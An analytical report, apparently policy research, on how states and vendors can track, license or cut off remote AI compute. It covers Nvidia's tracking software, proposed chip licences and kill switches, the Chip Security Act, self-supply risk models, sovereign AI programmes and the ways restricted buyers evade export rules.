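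The agent supports Hopper chips, but attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). If the Brazilian company's 4,000 GPUs are H100s, which are Hopper chips, Nvidia would be relying on reports from software that the operator controls, without signatures from the chips to confirm them.

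Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 as an optional service. In early November 2026 it reportedly made enrolment a condition for Southeast Asian companies that want to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, who get preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg, adds that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

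On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. That would include the French provider. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person. Even if all of those GPUs were B300s, they would be equivalent to about 230,000 H100s, a third of what the large Johor and Batam sites added between January and October. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

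Fleet Intelligence only monitors GPUs and can't disable them or change how they behave, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. An operator can also remove it. A government that had seized the French provider's machines would probably erase the monitoring agent along with everything else, and Nvidia would see only that 4,000 GPUs had stopped reporting.

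A provider that wants to keep buying chips has more reason to accept the software. An American server company with a hub in Malaysia told Martin it would gladly adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

More detailed reporting would need changes to the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic between chips. A future chip could sign these counts so that an operator couldn't understate them. One design, FlexHEG, puts an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to monitor every instruction and data transfer. The paper cites an assessment that such on-chip mechanisms are at "low technological readiness" because nobody has a working prototype.

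### Licences that a chip has to renew

Only licensing would let someone outside the data centre stop a chip after its holder had taken full control of the building. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and a way to recognise the licence issuer's signature. The issuer could be Nvidia or a government agency.
2. The chip sends the issuer its identity and a new random number.
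3. If the issuer wants the chip to keep running, it signs a permit for that chip and that number. The permit covers a fixed period or a fixed amount of computation.
4. The chip checks the signature and runs at full speed until the permit expires. Without a new permit, it then stops or slows down.

The random number stops the holder from reusing an old permit, and the chip's identity stops them from copying a permit to other chips. The chip also needs a clock or counter that nobody can turn back. It doesn't need a permanent internet connection, because someone could bring the permits on a memory stick.

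Ordinary products already use parts of this scheme. In 2023 Intel began selling server processors with extra functions that stayed off until the customer bought a licence. Nvidia's software for dividing a GPU among virtual machines restricts any virtual machine that can't get a licence. But a state that has seized a cluster has a much stronger reason to attack such restrictions than most customers of these products do.

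How long a permit lasts determines how quickly a cut-off takes effect and how much harm a fault can do. The table assumes that a chip requests its next permit halfway through the current one.

| Length of permit | Time until a refused chip stops | Longest failure of the licence service that every chip survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 to 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 30 days | 15 to 30 days | 15 days |
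| 1 year | 6 to 12 months | 6 months |

If permits lasted a year, whoever seized the machines could still finish a 90-day training run. One-day permits would prevent that, but a half-day failure at the issuer would begin to disable chips around the world.

Licensing would also shift power to whoever issues the licences. Today the chip vendor's control over an existing cluster takes months or years to have much effect. An American issuer of 30-day licences could stop the same cluster within a month, whatever Malaysia, France or the provider wanted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions a compromise in which the verifying side sees the licences but can't veto them. This might reassure foreign buyers, but the verifying side could not then cut off a cluster by refusing a licence.

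### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress is close to requiring a check on where chips are, but not a way to disable them. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include the act in the annual defence bill. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century. The same package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which also aims to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips abroad and might give the November rule a firmer legal basis.

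The March text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic inspections would meet this requirement, and that an operator can hide things before an announced inspection. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) also lists timed signals from landmark servers, and certificates from American companies that they still control their chips. Amazon might therefore be able to comply by providing a certificate, while the French provider would need inspectors or software.

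The industry has given different answers about whether tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who supports the bill, as saying that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account, but the company's later decision to require foreign neoclouds to use tracking software makes it more believable.

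In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill to track chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act adopted only the tracking. He now intends to introduce a separate bill next year requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

### A state that has the chips in its hands

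A licence would have to withstand an attacker with good laboratories and thousands of chips to take apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls licences added to current chips through a firmware update "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". It suggests adding security cameras to reveal tampering, but a government that has seized the building can remove them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds severe, unsolved security problems even in chips designed with such controls from the start.

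Past attacks on weaker protections support this pessimism. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency ether. It accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from one model, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash published software that removed it from most of the others. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It requires physical access to the server and equipment that costs less than $1,000. The researchers extracted the keys that Intel processors use for attestation, not keys from the GPU, and used them to get around Nvidia's confidential computing.

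A cut-off built into the chips is much harder to defeat if the attacker has to break each chip separately. If extracting a key took a technician one day per chip, 20 technicians would need 200 working days for the 4,000 GPUs in Malaysia, and the GPUs would lose much of their value in the meantime. But a flaw in the firmware that all the chips share could let the attacker unlock every one in an afternoon.

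The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the Chip Security Act, concedes that attackers can fool software checks more easily than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that such checks still deter smugglers cheaply because a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument about smugglers, who must keep up the deception as long as they use the chips, but it applies less to a government that has openly seized a cluster and only needs the chips to run.

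### The dispute over kill switches

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology. The Chinese government also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, which may have been another motive for the summons.

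Nvidia denied the allegation. A few days later, it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). When it launched its tracking software, it said again that "There is no kill switch", according to VietnamStar.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it doesn't require a way to disable chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reads the draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process, and as leaving deliberate slowdowns to a later study. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that chips already send out a lot of data about temperature and power, so a location report is a small addition, and that working prototypes exist on the H100. Nvidia's conduct now supports them on location reporting. Nvidia's security argument is much stronger against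 licensing, which Foster has wanted since 2025.

A licensing system would need signing keys, which can be stolen. In 2022 hackers published two of Nvidia's expired code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. A thief with a licence issuer's key could unlock seized chips, and one who took over the issuing system could stop everyone else's. Modern GPUs already accept only firmware signed by Nvidia, so the theft of that key would be a disaster today, but licensing would add a second system that every data centre depended on every day.

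Accidents could do as much damage as hackers. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's equipment cut off mobile data to tens of millions of people on Britain's O2 network for about a day. Training runs are especially sensitive because the failure of one chip usually interrupts the whole job. If 4,000 GPUs renewed their permits every day and one renewal in 10,000 failed, a chip would stop every two or three days.

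### Old chips and other vendors

Chips already in data centres have no licensing mechanism, and a holder who expects a dispute won't install firmware that adds one. If Nvidia built licensing into every chip it sold from 2028 and operators kept their chips for five years, some clusters would lack it until the end of 2032. The Chip Security Act would only make chips easier to find, but it might apply to older ones sooner, because it covers transfers within a foreign country and BIS counts some new rental contracts as transfers.

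Huang gives a different reason to think a kill switch is unnecessary. He told shareholders in June that data centres need "trusted hardware, software, networking, and continuing support", and that building one from smuggled parts is futile, according to The Next Web (2026). Chinese buyers evidently disagree, since they pay $2.8 million for a smuggled rack.

Buyers who object to an American off switch can't easily go elsewhere now. AMD's chips would fall under the same US law. Chinese vendors can't meet demand at home, where buyers want far more than 5 million AI chips this year and will get at most 3.5 million, about 1 million of them made overseas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Because of that shortage, Washington could probably impose licensing in the next few years without losing many customers. Governments planning data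 centres for the 2030s would have a strong reason to pay for alternatives, though a Chinese chip could come with a similar switch controlled by Beijing.

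## Does supplying one's own power, chips or home capacity reduce dependence?

When a user starts supplying something for itself, the previous supplier can no longer cut it off, but the user often needs a new supplier for something else. For example, a company that builds a gas plant beside its data centre no longer depends on the grid operator, but it now depends on whoever sells the gas. How much the company gains depends on how likely each of the two is to cut it off.

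| What the user supplies | Who loses a switch | Who keeps or gains one |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from its own plant | Grid company | Fuel supplier, turbine maker, the host's permit offices |
| Cooling that doesn't evaporate water | Water utility | Electricity supplier |
| A private cable or satellite link | Local telecom carriers | The host's telecoms regulator, the satellite operator and its home state |
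| Its own chips in colocation | Provider | Building operator, chip-supplier state |
| Its own staff | Provider's administrators | The host's immigration office and courts |
| A second host | Either host acting alone | Chip-supplier state, any provider that serves both sites |
| A reserve at home | Foreign host and provider | Chip-supplier state, the home power company |

Except for the reserve at home, none of these stops the host's police from entering the building.

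### A power plant beside the data centre

Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, is getting its own power plant. Aigazine, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that the plant will have four 340-megawatt gas turbines, which should deliver about one gigawatt in the desert heat. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the first 200 megawatts of computing equipment will start up in December 2026 and the full 1,000 megawatts around January 2028, at a total cost of $37.9 billion. Epoch AI's latest satellite image is a year old, but El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* also describes the first phase as almost finished.

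One turbine produces about 250 megawatts in that heat. If cooling and other equipment add a fifth to the chips' consumption, the first phase needs 240 megawatts, so one turbine can run it with the other three in reserve. The full site would need 1,200 megawatts, more than the four turbines can produce together. Unless the builders add turbines, the site will need outside power by the time it is complete.

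The turbines also need gas. The UAE gets most of its gas from the state oil company ADNOC and imports some by pipeline from Qatar, so the Emirati government can stop the turbines by cutting off their gas. Stored fuel wouldn't last long. If the turbines could burn diesel instead, generating a gigawatt would take about six million litres a day, or some 180 tanker lorries.

For OpenAI, the main foreign tenant, the plant offers even less independence. G42 leads the project and probably owns the chips, and the UAE's national security adviser controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. If G42 also runs the turbines, the turbines protect OpenAI from a grid failure but not from a decision by the Emirati government. MEES reports that the state company Ewec has a 24-year contract to buy power from another plant meant for data centres, the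 one-gigawatt Al Dhafra gas plant, due in 2027.

American developers build on-site plants mainly to save time. At least three of the seven Stargate sites in the United States will burn gas on site to avoid the long queue for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Argus reports that a planned 2.67-gigawatt gas plant in Texas will start operating beside a Microsoft data centre without a grid connection. Chevron will supply the electricity, so Microsoft will depend on one company's plant instead of a grid supplied by many plants.

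### Cooling, network links, chips and staff

Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, so the water utility can shut them down by cutting off their supply. A closed loop reuses the same liquid, so the site can keep running if that happens. At least six of the seven US Stargate sites will use closed loops, mostly because of public concern about water. Epoch AI expects this choice and the on-site power plants to raise costs.

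A private cable avoids the local carriers but still needs a landing licence and a route across the host's land. A satellite link needs neither, but the satellite operator can refuse service. Elon Musk says he refused a Ukrainian request in 2022 to extend SpaceX's Starlink service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Satellite links are also slow. At 200 megabits a second, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes about 22 hours to download. Such a link is fast enough to copy a finished model out of the country or control a training run, but far too slow to serve the public from a large data centre.

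If the Brazilian company replaced its 4,000 rented GPUs with its own in colocation, it would need its own technicians in Malaysia. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a cluster of that size would be interrupted about twice a day. Engineers in São Paulo could restart a failed job remotely but couldn't replace a broken GPU. Malaysia could cancel the visas of Brazilian technicians, and a Malaysian court could order Malaysian technicians to stop work.

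### A simple model of the risk

A user keeps access only if every layer keeps working, so the chance of keeping it is the product of the chances for each layer. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of a cut-off is 3% from the host's power supply, 2% from the host's law, 2% from the provider and 4% from the chip supplier. The chance of keeping access for the year is then 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.894, which leaves a risk of about 10.6%.

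A user with its own power plant removes the 3% risk of losing power, provided the plant never fails. The chance of keeping access then rises to 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.922, and the risk of losing it falls to 7.8%.

With two hosts, the user loses everything only if both fail or the chip supplier cuts the user off. The chance that any of one host's own layers fails in a year is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 6.8%. The chance that both hosts fail in the same year is 0.068², or about 0.5%. Including the shared chip supplier, the total risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.995, or about 4.4%, nearly all of it from the supplier.

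| Arrangement | Yearly risk of losing everything |
|---|---|
| One host, no self-supply | 10.6% |
| One host, own power | 7.8% |
| Two hosts with the same provider | 6.1% |
| Two hosts with separate providers | 4.4% |

Over five years, roughly the useful life of a GPU, the risk is about 43% in the first row and 20% in the last, if the user replaces any lost host within the year. But a second host makes cut-offs more frequent, with about a 17% chance each year of losing at least one of the two sites, although each cut-off removes only part of the user's compute.

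The most important of the model's assumptions is that the risks are independent. For a single site, risks that tend to strike together would make the total smaller, and the total can never exceed the sum of the four, which is 11%. Independence matters more with two hosts. A 2% yearly chance of a regional war that stops both would raise the risk from 4.4% to 6.4%. If whatever stopped one host always stopped the other, the second host would not reduce the risk, which would return to 10.6%.

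A host government can also switch to another method if one is blocked. Suppose that one of the three percentage points for power comes from deliberate cut-offs, and that the government would close the site by law if it couldn't cut the power. Supplying its own power would then reduce the user's total risk only to 8.7%, because the user would be protected against blackouts but not against the government.

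The model also treats every cut-off as immediate. If a chip-supplier state only refuses new shipments, the existing GPUs keep running for months or years, so the 4% overstates the risk for a user that can manage with an ageing cluster. But the US government can act faster through an American provider, so for users of one, the provider and chip-supplier risks are not independent.

The risk from chip suppliers is the hardest to spread. AMD's chips fall under the same US law as Nvidia's, and Chinese vendors have few to spare. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could breach US export rules. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, so it gave up Chinese vendors as a second source.

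The UAE is considering spreading out its data centres, but only within the country. In September Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials would probably replace the single five-gigawatt campus with a network of smaller sites. They had begun reviewing their plans soon after Iran started firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost (Stan 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). G42 says work is progressing as planned. Several sites would be harder for Iran to destroy at once, but they would all still depend on one host government and on one state for their chips.

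### Which dependence "sovereign AI" programmes remove

Governments have begun to spend heavily on "sovereign AI", which runs on infrastructure they control. A national data centre with a domestic operator removes the foreign host and the foreign provider. If electricity at home carries the same 3% risk, the total risk in the model falls from 10.6% to 6.9%, and more than half of what remains comes from the chip supplier. If an American company runs the data centre, the total is 8.7%.

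Most programmes have foreign partners. Richardson and colleagues found that 537 of the 775 projects they studied involved another country's government or companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner and four fifths of those partners are American. According to the index, building national data centres to escape American clouds mostly moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

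The table draws on Woodward and Rogoyski's survey of these programmes. The number of Indian GPUs comes from *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026).

| Programme | What it is building | Dependence it reduces | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Five gigawatts of data centres, its own Falcon models | Foreign hosts | US chips, US conditions on work with China |
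| Saudi Arabia | 2,200 megawatts of data centres | Foreign hosts | US technology rules |
| European Union | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Foreign hosts and providers | Imported chips |
| India | 34,381 GPUs at 14 cloud providers, models in Indian languages | Foreign hosts, some foreign providers | Foreign chips and capital |
| Kenya | Geothermal data centres with foreign partners | Foreign hosts | Foreign platforms and hardware |

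Home capacity also doesn't help a user whose model runs elsewhere. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone. British users lost access too, although Britain had increased its public AI computing capacity about tenfold in a year. Foreign users got the more widely used model back on 1 July.

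### The comparison with oil

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have turned sovereignty into a product. Nvidia sells "sovereign" AI factories and the big American cloud providers sell "sovereign" clouds, which lets the sellers decide what "sovereign" means. A government may then own the building and the data but still depend on the seller to run the system.

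The paper compares this with 20th-century American and British oil companies in the Middle East. Aramco, then an American company, presented its work in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernise the country, much as Nvidia now does with its customers. Later contracts gave the oil states more formal control, but the states often couldn't check what the companies were doing. After nationalisation they still needed foreign experts, because local workers had mostly learned to operate particular vendors' machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad.

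Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in Nvidia's software and training. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and its guide to building sovereign models relies on its own NeMo tools. The tools are open source, but using them in a commercial service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. For 4,000 GPUs, that is at least $18 million a year, about a quarter of the cost of renting them at $2 per GPU per hour. A country that builds its systems this way keeps paying Nvidia every year and trains its engineers on tools that tie them to the company.

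The paper acknowledges that the comparison between oil and AI companies is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy a resource under the host's soil, whereas AI companies come to sell something they say any country can produce. This difference probably makes the AI buyer's position worse, because nationalised chips, unlike a nationalised oil field, don't last the decades it takes to train local engineers.

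The comparison suggests a useful test for these programmes. Yew and colleagues propose measuring how much technology a seller actually transfers, including whether local institutions can host and modify a model without the vendor's tools. Saudi Arabia already scores Aramco's suppliers on local training, research and wages. A government could apply the same kind of test to Nvidia before signing a deal, while it can still choose another seller.

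### What building at home costs in energy and water

Self-supply can also use scarce local resources. Syed and colleagues model a cluster of 1,024 H100s in each of four countries, assuming the country's current electricity mix and an inefficient data centre that uses 1.8 times as much electricity as its computing equipment alone.

| Location | Water a year with evaporative cooling | CO₂ a year |
|---|---|---|
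| UAE | 34.3 million litres | 9,624 tonnes |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 million litres | 14,330 tonnes |
| India | 22.9 million litres | 13,795 tonnes |
| Kenya | 13.7 million litres | 1,964 tonnes |

If a company in Bangladesh rented the same compute in Sweden, the modelled emissions would be about 412 tonnes in an equally inefficient building, or about 275 tonnes in a modern one.

In the UAE, a small cluster of 1,024 GPUs would evaporate about as much water as 190 residents use. With the same cooling, a full gigawatt of chips would evaporate about 26 billion litres a year, as much as 140,000 residents use, though Epoch AI lists Stargate UAE's cooling method as unknown. The UAE desalinates much of its drinking water, which takes additional energy. Electricity may be the greater burden, since the planned five-gigawatt campus could use as much as a quarter of the country's current demand, according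 to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

Syed and colleagues conclude that no country can maximise control over AI, protect the environment and keep water and electricity affordable for its citizens all at once. This seems too strict for water. In their model, immersing servers in a cooling liquid reduces their water use in the UAE by 98%, so a rich country can largely avoid the problem by paying for such cooling. Bangladesh has a harder choice, because its grid is unreliable and runs almost entirely on fossil fuels, and more than a fifth of its land floods in an average year.

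Less ambitious programmes need far less electricity, so a country that mainly wants a model in its own language can do without a gigawatt campus. The paper estimates that adapting an existing model on eight GPUs for a week takes 1.7 megawatt-hours, whereas training a leading model on 25,000 GPUs for 90 days takes 68,850.

### A user that the host can't restrain

A user that needs the host less is also harder for the host to restrain. Suppose a foreign army ran its own GPUs in Malaysia with its own power plant, staff and satellite link. No provider would check its identity or record how much compute it used, and the grid company's meters would show nothing. If Malaysia objected to what the army was doing, it could send police to the site or block fuel deliveries, but it would have few milder options.

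The US naval base at Guantánamo Bay no longer depends on Cuba for utilities. After Cuba cut off the base's water in February 1964, the US Navy brought in water by ship, then built a plant to desalinate seawater and generate electricity. Cuba still wants the base gone but can't risk attacking it. Most foreign data centres have no military protection, so their hosts could still close them by force even if they supplied their own power and water.

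A host that wants to keep milder options therefore has to secure them before construction. It could require a grid connection, fuel records or regular inspections as a condition of the permit. The user may dislike these terms, but they can also protect the user, because a host that can fine a site or ration its power has less reason to raid it.

### The case for depending on each other

Some researchers think full independence is the wrong goal. Singh and Sengupta (2025) warn in *Sovereign AI* that extreme measures such as banning foreign clouds can harm innovation and trade, especially in small economies. They want states to balance autonomy with selective openness. Even the United States isn't self-sufficient, because its chip designers need Asian factories, which need foreign equipment. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) calls this "asymmetric interdependence".

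Mutual dependence protects both sides in principle, but it has not always deterred Washington. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so cutting off foreigners costs them money. Woodward and Rogoyski make this point but add that the June 2026 order went ahead anyway. The United States also sanctioned the International Criminal Court, which sits in the Netherlands, even though every maker of the most advanced chips needs machines from the Dutch company ASML. This dependence didn't prevent the sanctions, probably because stopping ASML's exports would be far too drastic a response and would hurt the Netherlands as well.

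Satellite navigation is a precedent for self-supply. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signals in a crisis, and this possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo, at great expense and even though the two are allies. Most phones now use both systems, so Europe gained a fallback without giving up GPS. Compute is harder to duplicate because chips need replacing every few years and Europe still has to import them.

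For most commercial work, interdependence is better than self-supply. A company that can tolerate a few days' interruption is better off with a second provider and a copy of its data than with its own power plant. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments also negotiate for published criteria, advance notice and exceptions for allies. Self-supply makes sense for the small part of a state's work that can't be interrupted while it negotiates.

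### What a military reserve at home must cover

An army most needs compute in a crisis, which is also when others have most reason to cut it off, so it can't plan around an average yearly risk. Its reserve should therefore cover the work it can't stop, such as translation, image analysis, logistics and cyber defence. The reserve doesn't need to cover training leading models, which would be unlikely to finish in time.

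The reserve must include the model as well as the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) locally, with enough hardware to run them, and regularly practising the switch from the foreign service. The army also needs recent data, software that runs without contacting its vendor, and staff who can maintain the system. A small part of the cluster is enough to adapt models to new equipment or an unfamiliar dialect.

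Many states can afford enough chips of their own to run a large model. Kimi K3, a large open Chinese model, runs best on groups of at least 64 AI chips, according to its developer. An army that wanted ten copies of a model this size at each of two sites would need 1,280 chips, or about 1,400 with spares. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-GPU cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion. At the same price per chip, 1,400 chips would cost roughly $42 million to $70 million. If the chips were H100s in the inefficient buildings that Syed and colleagues assume, the two sites together would draw about three megawatts. Running both sites on diesel for a month would take nearly 600,000 litres.

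Such a reserve would keep working at least until the spares ran out, even if the host, the provider and the chip supplier all cut the army off on the same day. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US government similarly told its own national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

A reserve at home is also within reach of an enemy's missiles. The UAE is considering putting facilities for military data underground or inside mountains, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. Ukraine instead moved government data to clouds abroad in 2022, where Russian missiles couldn't destroy it. An army that expects attacks on its own territory needs both a reserve at home and an encrypted copy abroad, preferably in a country unlikely to join the same war.

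## What can restrictions on remote compute not reach?

Cutting off a user's access to remote compute can't undo what the user has already done with it. Users who need large clusters for years would lose a lot if they were cut off, but restrictions may only delay those who need a few hundred chips for a few months or who can rent chips under another company's name.

### Models that have already left the data centre

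The Brazilian company needs months to train its model in Malaysia but can copy it home in less than an hour. A model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes, which take about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line. If the provider suspends the account after that, the company loses access to the GPUs but keeps the model. A cut-off also cannot take back a model whose developer has already published the weights, as Moonshot has with Kimi K3.

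How useful a copy is depends on how many people its owner wants to serve. Suppose one chip generates 500 tokens (word fragments) a second and an average answer takes 1,000 tokens. A company that gives 10 million people 20 answers a day each needs about 4,600 chips on average, and perhaps twice as many at the busiest hour. An army whose 5,000 analysts and planners each ask 200 questions a day needs 23 chips, and 46 at the busiest hour. The smallest group of chips that Kimi K3's developer recommends, 64, would be enough for the army.

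| User | Effect of a cut-off | Chips needed to resume elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Company in the middle of a training run | Stops the run, but the company keeps any checkpoint it has copied out | 4,000 in the Brazilian case |
| Company serving 10 million people | Ends the service at once, but the company keeps its model | About 9,000 |
| Army with 5,000 users and a copy of the model | Ends remote use, but the army keeps the model | 64 |

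The company serving the public is the most exposed to a cutoff, because its customers would notice within minutes and few providers have 9,000 chips free. The army would lose very little if it already owns 64 chips. To deny the army the model, a government would have had to act while the developer was still training it.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that publishing a model's weights does not spread its capabilities on a large scale. Running the model for many users still takes large clusters of specialised chips, which most people can't afford, so governments can still intervene there. A copied model also becomes outdated, and an army without the compute to retrain or replace it would still be using a 2026 model in 2028. That is probably good enough for translation, but less so for cyber defence if attackers have newer models.

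### What a company can do below the threshold

The US rule on remote access lets restricted companies rent up to 757 H100s at one site without a licence. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

That is enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. A cluster of 757 such chips could do that training in about five months, not counting the experiments beforehand. The same cluster could instead run 11 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 and, by the arithmetic above, serve about 800,000 people a day.

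Better algorithms loosen this limit by getting more out of the same computation, but better chips don't, because BIS counts computing power rather than chips. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that has held for the four years since OpenAI trained GPT-4, 757 H100s could now train a model to match the original GPT-4 in about two weeks. Even at the slow end of the range, it would take about ten weeks.

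Leading developers apply the same algorithms to far more compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest data centres at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 400 times the 757 H100s that the threshold allows. The threshold can therefore help the US government keep American developers ahead. It is much less useful for preventing companies from developing a particular dangerous capability, because once a company can train a model with that capability on 757 H100s, it will need fewer chips every year. BIS could lower the threshold, but then providers would have to check many more customers.

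Some other US controls may still apply to smaller customers. A BIS policy statement of May 2025 treats training a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country as a warning sign, because the model could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A foreign company that trains such a model risks being added to the Entity List. But a provider that rents a customer 200 chips out of thousands will rarely know what the customer is training.

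### Customers behind other companies

BIS wants data centres to check indirect ownership so that restricted companies can't escape the remote-access rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs" (quoted in National Law Review, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers a company that moves from Beijing to Singapore but keeps its Chinese owners. In *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), Jones Day reads the rule as covering any company that someone in a listed country owns or controls, which would include the relocated company.

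Resellers make it harder to check who owns a customer. If the French provider rents to a reseller in Singapore, which rents to a software company in Dubai, the French provider has a contract only with the reseller. It has to rely on the reseller to find out who owns the software company, and the reseller would lose a customer if it found a restricted owner.

The Entity List has a similar weakness. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities, because it was concerned that listed companies were creating new foreign companies to get around the list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Publishes 50% 'Affiliates Rule'* (2025). Six weeks later BIS suspended the change for a year, as Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) reports, and it has since extended the suspension. For now, BIS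 has to find and list each affiliate by name. The 50% test would also have missed some affiliates. Rosneft, for example, holds 49.13% of Nayara, which the EU sanctioned by name.

Foreign operators do most of this checking, and they have a financial reason not to look closely. If the French provider discovers that a good customer has a Chinese parent, it loses the rental income or has to apply for a licence. The threat of losing access to new chips does little to deter an operator that plans to run its current GPUs until they wear out.

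A large customer is harder to disguise. A small front company can rent 500 chips without attracting much attention, but an order for 50,000 involves banks, engineers and months of negotiation, and often attracts journalists.

### Detection time and training time

The best-documented case so far is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to a New York Times investigation described in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, and Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

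US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, within about two years of its founding. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put it on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* assumes that a training run lasts three months at most. The table compares this limit with Megaspeed and two earlier cases.

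| Case | Time taken | Complete 90-day runs that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed, from the start of the investigation to the Entity List | 23 to 35 months | 7 to 11 |
| Megaspeed, from the request for records to Nvidia's "no sell" list | About a month | None |
| Unit 8200, from the first article to Microsoft's cut-off | 50 days | None |
| Tencent's lease from Oracle, from the first report to the reported cancellation | About five weeks | None |

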